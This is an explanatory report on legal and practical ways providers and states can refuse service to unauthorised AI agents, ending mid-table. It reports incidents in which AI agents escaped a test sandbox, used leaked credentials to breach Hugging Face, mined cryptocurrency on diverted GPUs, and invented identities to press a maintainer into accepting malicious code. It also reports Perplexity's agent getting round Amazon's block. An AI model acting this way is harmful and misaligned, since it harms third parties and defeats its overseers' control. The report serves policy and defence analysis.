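# Refusing service to unauthorised AI agents: what cloud providers, payment companies and states can do without a binding mandate

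## What is an unauthorised AI agent, and what services does it need?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes sequences of actions through software tools, such as renting a server or making a payment, with little human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write and test software, answer customers and place orders. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Normally the principal opens the accounts, pays the bills and can switch the agent off, so companies that sell services to the agent have an ordinary customer.

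An AI agent is unauthorised if it holds accounts, money or compute (processing capacity, usually rented from a cloud provider) that neither its principal nor the rightful account holder permitted it to have, or uses them in a way that neither permitted. It does not have to cause harm. An agent that rents a second server against its instructions is unauthorised even if it only uses the server to sort files. An agent that runs scams for a fraudster, or that a thief runs on stolen model access, falls outside this definition because it is doing what its principal wants, and a person is responsible for the crime.

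An unauthorised AI agent runs mostly on services that belong to others. A third-party provider is a company that supplies hosting, model access, payments, domain names or similar services and is neither the agent's developer nor its principal. A binding mandate is a law, sanction or court order that obliges a provider to refuse service. For example, a bank must refuse a customer on a sanctions list, and a hosting company must obey a court order to take down a site. Where no binding mandate covers an unauthorised agent, its chances of staying in operation depend on the choices of providers and of the states that register companies and license banks.

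### Four cases

An agent can come to hold something without permission in four ways, and the provider sees something different each time.

An opened account is one the agent registered itself. An agent told to compare server prices might, for instance, sign up with a hosting company under an invented name. The provider sees a new customer whose details are false or missing.

An agent hijacks an account when it gets into one that belongs to someone else. For example, a programmer might leave a password in a public file, where the agent finds it and logs in as the programmer. The provider sees an existing customer, perhaps one who is behaving oddly.

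An overstepped account is one that the agent was authorised to use, but for a different purpose. For example, a firm gives an agent access to its cloud account to test a program, and the agent runs a different job on the same machines. The customer and password are both legitimate, so the provider can detect the misuse only from the pattern of use.

An ownerless account is one whose principal has gone. For example, a start-up might close with a year of hosting paid for, while its customer-service agent keeps answering messages and spending the balance. The provider sees nothing wrong until a payment fails or the account holder doesn't reply to an email.

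One agent can fall into several of these categories within a day, as the agents in the incidents below did. The distinction still matters because a measure that works against false sign-ups may be useless against stolen passwords.

### What a running agent has to obtain

An agent may need fairly few things. Some company or office can refuse to provide each of them, though how it refuses differs from one to the next.

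| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What a refusal consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting: a machine on which its program runs | Cloud and hosting companies | Declining the sign-up, suspending the account, shutting down the machine |
| Access to a model over the internet | Model companies, and hosts that serve openly published models | Declining to issue an access key, or cancelling it |
| Its own copy of a model, as an alternative to access | Companies that rent out the specialised chips (GPUs) needed to run it | Declining to rent the chips, or ending the rental |
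| Money | Banks, card companies, payment processors, issuers of digital currencies | Declining to open an account, blocking a payment, freezing a balance |
| A domain name | Registrars and the registries behind them | Declining the registration, suspending the name |
| A phone number | Telephone operators and resellers | Declining to activate the number, disconnecting it |
| A company | A state's company registrar, often by way of a formation agent | Rejecting the filing, or deregistering the company |

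An unauthorised AI agent needs hosting and a model. Money is nearly as essential, although free trials and free tiers can sustain a small agent for some time. Cloud companies generally expect a card or bank account in the name of a person or firm. For this reason, *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents that earn their own income use hardware outside the large clouds.

An agent can do without the last three items, but each of them helps it get the others. Many services send a code to a phone number before they open an account, so a phone operator that disconnects an agent's number also stops the agent from using it to sign up for those services. A registered company can apply for a bank account and lease servers in its own name. The company registrar is the only supplier in the table that is part of the state.

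Refusals also differ in what the provider must know. To decline a sign-up, a company has to learn something about an applicant it has never dealt with. To suspend an account or freeze a balance, it has to notice, or hear from someone else, that an unauthorised agent controls an existing customer's account.

### Copying the model and copying the agent

An AI "copying itself" can mean two very different things, and whether a model company can stop it depends on what the agent copied.

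An AI agent consists of a model, a program that runs it and a few text files. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produced by training. The program sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model returns and reports the results back. The text files contain the agent's instructions, notes and task list. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that spread widely in early 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up one terabyte. A home connection that uploads ten megabits a second could send the text files in a small fraction of a second, but would need more than nine days to send the weights.

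The text files are easy to copy and anyone can download the surrounding program, so a server and an access key are enough to start a second agent with the same instructions and memory. But the copy has no model of its own, so each step it takes is a request to a model company, charged to an account that the company can close. The agent, or a person helping it, can then switch to another company's model, and many hosts serve capable models with openly published weights, so one company's refusal may not stop the agent.

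An agent with its own copy of a model's weights, whether stolen or, for an open model, lawfully downloaded, no longer needs the model company. It needs far more hardware, though, and depends on whoever owns it. At two bytes per parameter, the terabyte in the example takes thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load, though compressed versions need less. The agent has to rent those GPUs from someone, and a cloud company is more likely to take an interest in a customer of that size than in one with a single cheap server.

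### Where the agents in three incidents got their resources

The best evidence about what unauthorised agents use comes from three disclosures by the organisations that were running them. All three concern training or testing rather than a product in ordinary use.

The largest incident began at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned its production safeguards off and confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment without direct access to the internet. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents reached the internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and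 the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The evaluation group METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their assigned tasks.

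The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions to their test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. On either reading, the accounts and machines they acquired were a means to that end, and they took whichever ones they came across. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for the others. OpenAI (2026) stated in an update of 28 July that the agents also got into four accounts on four services outside Hugging Face. They used one as a relay and staging path and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

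The storage account belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1". The account's credential had also been publicly exposed, and the agents kept data and further credentials there from 9 to 13 July. The relay seems to have been at Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing capacity. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services, according to Quartz (2026). A Modal customer had put an application online that required no login. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that anyone on the internet could use it to run code, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). An agent did so and then took control of the customer's container, the walled-off portion of a machine that Modal had rented out. OpenAI and Modal both say that Modal's own platform stayed intact.

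The agents also used screenshot services, sites for sharing text snippets and other public web tools, and they did not break into any account or platform to do so.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its systems, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. An alert the day before about odd activity in its research systems had led its staff to the storage account, where they found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these and found the same storage account in its own inquiry. OpenAI had earlier chances to notice a problem, including on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to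 an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This chronology comes from OpenAI. METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, and its investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

The second disclosure is older and much shorter. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper that first appeared in December 2025, introduces ROME, an agent model that its developers trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. One morning the cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times, and when the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the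 agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do this, and its tasks did not require it.

ROME ran on chips in its developers' account, where the developers had put it, so it did not have to acquire any compute. The host's firewall raised the alarm, which is some encouraging evidence that providers can spot misuse. But ROME is an Alibaba project, so the cloud company was hardly a third party. The firewall also could show only that something on the servers was misbehaving, and the customer's own logs were needed to identify the agent as the source.

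The third comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. One agent posted public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used these accounts.

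These agents had not escaped. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI treats their conduct as unsanctioned, although they arguably broke no rule, because permission to download tools does not cover creating GitHub accounts for invented people. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional.

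The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code without any help from AISI. AISI notified GitHub later, before publishing, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service and helped to remove what they had left. GitHub also suspended the account the agent created, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

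### What a sign-up check could have stopped

If every provider in these incidents had verified new customers' identities before opening their accounts, how much would that have prevented?

Checks at sign-up would have stopped nothing that OpenAI describes in the Hugging Face attack. The 14 credentials and the storage account belonged to existing customers, who had already signed up. At Modal, the agent didn't need to sign up because a customer had left an application open to anyone. The agent was using hijacked accounts and, in Modal's case, a hijacked machine. Providers can guard against this by searching the public internet for their customers' leaked credentials and cancelling them, or by warning customers whose applications lack a login. A leaked credential can also give an agent hosting in another person's name without an application for a new account. In May, agents in an unrelated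 training run found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and host a small web application. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July attack.

Agents in the same incident often overstepped what they were authorised to do. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for fetching software packages, and they used it to build their message board. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on the internal package service. On 19 July agents also set up new networking services in OpenAI's public cloud account, which would have looked to the cloud company like an order from OpenAI.

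ROME is a clear case of overstepping. A sign-up check would not have stopped it, because Alibaba Cloud could have examined the developers' documents as closely as it liked and found them in order.

The AISI incident is the only one that depended on opening accounts, and an identity check might have worked there. If GitHub had required proof that each applicant was a real person, the agent would have had trouble registering its invented contributors, and later agents would have had no abandoned accounts to use. But the check would have had to be strict enough to stop an applicant that was deliberately inventing people, on a site that anyone can join for free. An agent with open internet access that could not register might also have searched for exposed credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

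That is at most one incident in three, but it is not a reliable rate. The organisations that disclosed these incidents were watching their systems and had detailed logs of what their agents had done, whereas an agent that opens an account under a plausible name and pays on time may never be noticed. Agents could well be opening accounts more often than the record suggests.

The record is thinner still on payments and ownerless agents. Money played almost no part, because the agents used free services, other people's accounts and hardware that their principals had already paid for. A payment company would therefore have had little to block. ROME's mining is the exception, since it could have brought in money. Each agent also had a principal who controlled its access to a model and could withdraw it. AISI did so within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI did so on 25 July, when it stopped all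 use of the research model. Only the providers could withdraw an ownerless agent's access, and they would have to discover for themselves that the customer had gone.

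## When may a company refuse to serve an AI agent?

A private company may generally choose its customers. The US Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) that a business may decide whom to deal with unless it is trying to create or keep a monopoly. Other legal systems start from a similar freedom of contract. A hosting company can therefore decline an agent's sign-up without proving that the agent is dangerous or has broken any law.

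The exceptions to a company's right to refuse service mostly protect people. Anti-discrimination law forbids companies from turning people away because of race or religion, and telephone companies and other utilities often have a duty to serve anyone who can pay, but neither rule gives an AI agent a right to an account.

Ending a contract takes more care than declining one, because the provider must follow its terms of service. These typically allow it to suspend an account immediately for false details, a security risk or an unpaid bill, and to close an account without a reason if it gives notice. A provider that goes beyond its terms breaches the contract. Iceland's Supreme Court found such a breach in 2013, after a card processor cut off donations to WikiLeaks. Under EU consumer law, a term may also be unfair if it lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless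 the business has serious grounds.

### Who the customer is when an agent signs up

An AI agent cannot be the customer. A party to a contract needs legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make agreements and be sued. AI systems lack it, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule it out. When an agent clicks "I accept" on a host's terms, the contract binds either a person or company behind the agent or nobody.

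The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, does not apply directly to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But agency law is still the nearest model for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The principal, meaning the person or company the agent acts for, is bound by a contract if it authorised the contract, if its own words or conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had authority, or if it approves the contract afterwards. Otherwise the principal can disown the contract, and a human agent is personally liable to the other side for claiming authority they lacked. Software cannot pay such a claim, so a provider that deals with an unauthorised AI agent may have nobody to bill.

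Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. The official commentary compares the program to a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. The Act's drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously as well as automatically, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

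The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade-law commission UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, deals more directly with unexpected actions by automated systems. It is a template with no legal force until a state enacts it. Under the Model Law, a system's action is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action if the person responsible could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

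Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to compare server prices, and the agent rents a server for €40 a month. The host can argue that the shopkeeper let the agent use a payment card and must accept what it bought. The shopkeeper can reply that the agent's task was to compare prices. If the agent gave the shopkeeper's real name, the host had no reason to suspect anything and will probably win. If the agent signed up under an invented name, the host did not know that the shopkeeper existed and will have trouble showing that it relied on anything the shopkeeper did.

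The EU's AI Act does not settle these questions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". But this uncertainty matters less than it first appears for a company that wants to refuse service. The company can enforce its terms against a principal if the contract binds one, and if the contract binds nobody, closing the account is not a breach.

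### What the provider may do in each of the four cases

If an agent opens an account with false details, the provider may decline the sign-up or, if it finds out later, suspend the account. Nobody rightfully holds the account, though other people may have an interest in it. If the agent signed up in a real person's name, EU data protection law entitles that person to have the false record corrected. If the agent paid with someone's card, the cardholder can dispute the charge. The agent's principal may also come forward, approve the contract and ask for the files.

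A hijacked account still belongs to its rightful holder. The provider may cancel the stolen credential and shut down whatever the agent started, and its terms normally let it freeze the whole account while it investigates. But it continues to owe the holder the service, so it should warn the holder promptly, keep the data intact and offer a way to regain access.

Cloud contracts tend to make the customer pay for what a hijacker used. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement, for instance, makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless Amazon's breach caused it. By contrast, payment law puts most of the loss on the bank. A US consumer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of noticing the theft is liable for at most $50 of the unauthorised transfers, and the usual limit in the EU is €50.

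The provider has the least room to act when a customer's agent exceeds its instructions. The customer gave the agent a valid credential, and the provider is entitled to treat requests made with it as the customer's own. If the agent breaks one of the provider's rules, for example by mining cryptocurrency where the terms forbid it, the provider may suspend the account. But an agent that rents a second server to sort files breaks only the customer's instructions, which the provider has never seen. A provider that cut off a paying customer on a guess could itself be in breach of contract. It can ask the customer whether the agent's requests are authorised, and it should act quickly once the customer tells it to stop the agent.

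That instruction from the customer can also determine who bears a loss. Under US rules on consumer bank transfers, a payment made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make payments. The rule refers to a "person", and how it applies to software is unsettled, so a consumer whose shopping agent overspends would be safer telling the bank promptly.

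The contract for an ownerless account usually continues for a time after the customer dies or is dissolved. A dissolved US company still exists in law while its affairs are wound up, a dead person's contracts pass to the estate, and whatever a dissolved British company still owned goes to the Crown. The provider may suspend the account when a payment fails, or send notice to the last known address and terminate the contract. Any prepaid balance and stored data belong to the liquidator, the heirs or the Crown. The provider should not keep the balance, and once it knows the customer is gone, it has good reason to stop the agent from spending it.

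### Amazon v. Perplexity

A provider that has withdrawn an agent's access may want a court to keep the agent out. In the United States, the obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that also lets companies sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether agents that act for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

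The defendant, Perplexity, is an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public part of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued in November.

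Unlike the four cases above, this case concerns the platform's permission. Comet's users had asked it to shop and let it into their own accounts, so both the principal and the rightful account holder had agreed, but the platform had not. The case matters for unauthorised agents because it tests what a company can do in court once it has told an agent to stay away.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. With users' consent, Power Ventures gathered their social media accounts in one place, and the court held it liable for continuing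 after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended the order against Perplexity during the appeal.

On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated it. In the court's view, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers itself, because its servers never contact Amazon's. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then sends the request to Amazon.

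The judges then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the assistant. They took "whoever" in the CFAA to mean a person, and described the assistant, however advanced, as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They therefore treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon. A claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

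According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, ordinary shoppers could have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity access their own accounts. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

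On 18 August, Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and it accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

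At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, issued no later than 1 December, a judge trimmed the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). None of these rulings is a final decision on who is right.

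### What the case means for an agent that nobody sent

The August ruling depends on a user who gave directions and a browser that ran on that user's machine. An unauthorised agent often has neither. It may run on a rented server and contact the host directly, which makes it more like Power Ventures than Comet. Cooley notes that the judges left room for a different result where an agent has more autonomy, or where the AI company's servers contact the website directly.

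Intent is likely to be the harder element to prove. If software cannot "access" a computer in the legal sense, the plaintiff must find a person who intentionally accessed it. No customer had directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not asked for the break-in. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises a similar difficulty in English law because it requires the offender to have known that the access was unauthorised.

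If a host tells a principal that its agent is using a stolen login and the principal leaves the agent running, a court could treat the continued access as the principal's own choice, because the principal now knows about it. A provider that suspends an account should therefore also tell whoever may control the agent, if it can find them. If the agent has no owner, there is nobody to tell, and computer-misuse law offers very little help.

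Other claims remain available. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) illustrates the effect of such terms with the case of hiQ, a data company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but later that year the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A company can also sue for trespass to chattels (interference with its property), although in California it must show that the intruder damaged the computer or impaired its working.

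All these claims need a defendant, but a company can block an agent without one because it does not have to go to court first. Amazon was free to block Comet, but its barrier reportedly kept the agent out for less than a day.

### When a platform shuts out a rival's agent

The same freedom lets a company exclude a competitor's agent and call this a safety measure. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its shop. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw a pop-up message about "an unauthorized AI agent". These users had sent Muse to shop for them, so it was unauthorised only in that Amazon had not approved it.

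Amazon has both security and commercial reasons. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials, although Meta said when it launched Muse that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) raises both kinds of concern again, accusing Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk and objecting that Comet does not offer shoppers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery.

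Perplexity's explanation is that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising on Amazon's pages. Both accounts may be true, since it is reasonable to worry about an agent that hides its identity and handles passwords, and a shop that sells advertising loses money when software does the shopping. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing on the evidence before it and thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, accepts that server operators need the power to fend off attacks but expects them to claim more power than they need.

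Competition law restrains a single company only if it is very powerful. US courts rarely force even a monopolist to deal with a rival, but EU law is stricter with dominant firms. *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025) concerned Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be an abuse of dominance if the company built the platform for others to use. The company may still refuse if it can show that the connection would endanger the platform's security or integrity.

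One practical test is whether the company holds its own agents to the same rule. Amazon argues that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Its own Buy for Me feature, launched in 2025, buys goods from other retailers' websites. Amazon's position would be consistent if it let those retailers opt out as easily as it wants to opt out of Muse. A rule against all agents without an identifiable principal would also be easier to defend than one that named Meta.

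### When companies refuse together

An agent refused by one provider can try another, so providers have a reason to act together. Competition law applies to such joint action even if none of them is dominant.

In the United States, *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) shows the legal risk of companies refusing service jointly. Dress designers were losing sales to copyists, and the law gave their designs little protection. Members of their guild agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the guild sent inspectors into the shops and ran its own tribunal to hear appeals. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful and described the guild as an "extra-governmental agency". The Court said the scheme would have been unlawful even if the copying had been illegal. Hosts that jointly punish misuse of their services could face the same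 objection, that private companies have taken on the role of police and courts.

Later cases are more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal. Unless the group has market power or controls something firms need to compete, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits under the "rule of reason". A year later, in a case about dentists, the Court added that automatic illegality is generally reserved for boycotts in which powerful firms cut off suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. Companies that share a list of stolen logins do not have that aim.

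Good intentions are not a complete defence, though. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Hosts could probably defend a rule against accounts in false names, but they would have much more trouble defending an agreement to stop renting cheap servers to anyone on the grounds that such servers attract agents.

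Companies face less antitrust risk when they share information about attacks than when they agree on how to respond. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such exchanges from antitrust law, though Congress wrote it to expire and has recently renewed it only for short periods. The exemption expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. A host may therefore tell other hosts which internet address an attack came from, but the Act does not protect an agreement that they will all refuse the customer.

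In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Companies can break it without signing anything, and the Court of Justice has held that a single meeting can be enough. An agreement that restricts competition is still allowed if it meets all four of these conditions: it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies must prove that it does, and the European Commission can fine those that break the prohibition up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A shared list of agents to refuse is more likely to be allowed if it has published criteria and a quick way to remove mistakes, and if each member decides for itself what to do with an entry.

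### When an official asks for the refusal

Governments often ask companies for help without ordering them to provide it. US officials may try to persuade a company to drop a customer, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening the company in order to suppress someone's speech.

In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official paper, demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site with an adult section. He had already failed to shut down a similar section on another site through the courts. His letter mentioned the law on money laundering, and both companies complied within days. In *Backpage v. Dart* the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered the sheriff to stop pressuring the card companies. He had no power to carry out his threat, but that made no difference because the companies had reason to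 fear trouble.

The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unlawful coercion if true. Lower courts look at the official's wording and power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune, so the NRA could not collect damages.

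These rulings protect speech, which limits their use here. An agent has no recognised right to free speech, and an ownerless agent has no principal who could bring a claim, so officials who press a host to switch off a stolen server are unlikely to face a free-speech challenge. The people who could sue are those the host cuts off by mistake, such as the publisher of a website that an agent helps to run. They would have to trace their loss to the official's threat, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed to do when they blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts.

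### Customers who have a right to an account or an explanation

Banks have less freedom than hosts to refuse customers. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against banks refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank dislikes for political reasons. It instructs regulators to look for such refusals and calls for banks to decide on individual, objective and risk-based grounds. The order is addressed to federal agencies and gives customers no new right to sue, but a bank that turned away every company that uses AI agents could have to justify the policy to its supervisor. It could more easily defend refusing an applicant because it could not establish who owned the business.

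Anyone legally resident in the EU, including people without a fixed address, has a right to a basic payment account. A 2014 directive gives the bank ten business days to open the account or refuse it. The bank must refuse if opening the account would breach the rules against money laundering, and in general it must explain a refusal in writing. The right belongs to consumers, defined as human beings, so neither an agent nor a company can claim it. A resident who uses an agent to fill in the form still has the right. The bank may insist on checking the person, but it should not reject the application merely because software submitted it.

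Hosting companies in the EU may refuse service more freely but must often give reasons. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that removes content or suspends an account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks its terms must send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The Act covers cloud and web hosting as well as social media. The duty to give reasons may not apply to every suspension, since a customer cut off for using too much computing power has not necessarily supplied any forbidden information.

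The host owes a statement of reasons only to natural and legal persons, so an agent is not strictly entitled to one. But the host can seldom be sure that no person is behind the account, so it should normally send the statement if it has an email address. If the agent opened the account, the agent itself may read the statement. Listing every signal the host relied on would help the agent avoid detection next time, so the host should state the facts and the rule it applied without describing its detection system. If the account was hijacked, the host should use contact details that predate the break-in, or the statement may go to the hijacker.

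### One host, ten hosts and a phone call

A two-person start-up that runs a local news site in an EU country might let an AI agent buy its servers. If the agent enters the company's registration number incorrectly on a form, a host could notice the mismatch, see software operating the account around the clock and conclude that the agent is unauthorised.

If the host acts alone, it may suspend the account under its terms on false details. It should send a statement of reasons, keep the files and return any unused balance that the contract does not let it keep. The founders can correct the number and appeal. If the host refuses to consider the appeal, they may have a claim for breach of contract, and in the meantime they can move the site to a competitor. Competition law gives them no further claim unless the host is dominant.

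Suppose that ten hosts, which together rent out most of the country's cheap servers, share a list. If the list contains the technical details of the account and each host makes its own checks, the second host may well find the typing error and accept the start-up. But if the ten have agreed to refuse every customer on the list, one mistake bars the site from all ten. The start-up can complain under Article 101, and the hosts will have to show that automatic refusal was necessary when a warning might have been enough. Their position would be worse if the start-up also sold hosting, because they would have shut out a competitor. Under US law, the hosts might not get the lenient treatment that the stationers' cooperative received, because of their combined market power.

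In the last version, there is no list. A minister phones each of the ten hosts, names the start-up and mentions that the government is reviewing their public contracts. All ten close the account that afternoon. The hosts may not have agreed on anything with one another, which helps them under competition law, but they no longer have the freedom to decide that justified the first host's refusal. In the United States, the case would closely resemble *Vullo*, with a news site as the injured party. In Europe, the founders could invoke freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Convention requires any state interference to have a basis in law and a phone call does not provide one.

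The call also gives the hosts little legal protection if they did coordinate. EU competition law excuses companies when legislation leaves them no choice, but not when a government only encourages them. Under US law, an official's informal approval does not create an exemption either. A binding order would have given the hosts a defence, and the founders could have challenged the order in court.

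## How can a provider tell which agents are authorised?

A provider that wants to refuse unauthorised agents and keep its other customers needs to know whether an applicant is software or a person. If it is software, the provider also needs to know which agent it is, who its principal is, and whether the principal permitted this particular act, such as renting a second server.

Several companies sell "know your agent" (KYA) checks, named after the "know your customer" (KYC) checks banks use to identify their customers. A complete KYA check would establish which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed the products and draft standards and found none that covers all three. The table shows what a provider can learn from each method if the method works as intended.

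| Method | Is it software? | Which agent? | Which principal? | Did the principal permit this act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Yes, if there is a signature | Only the web address that vouches for it, often a platform's | No | No |
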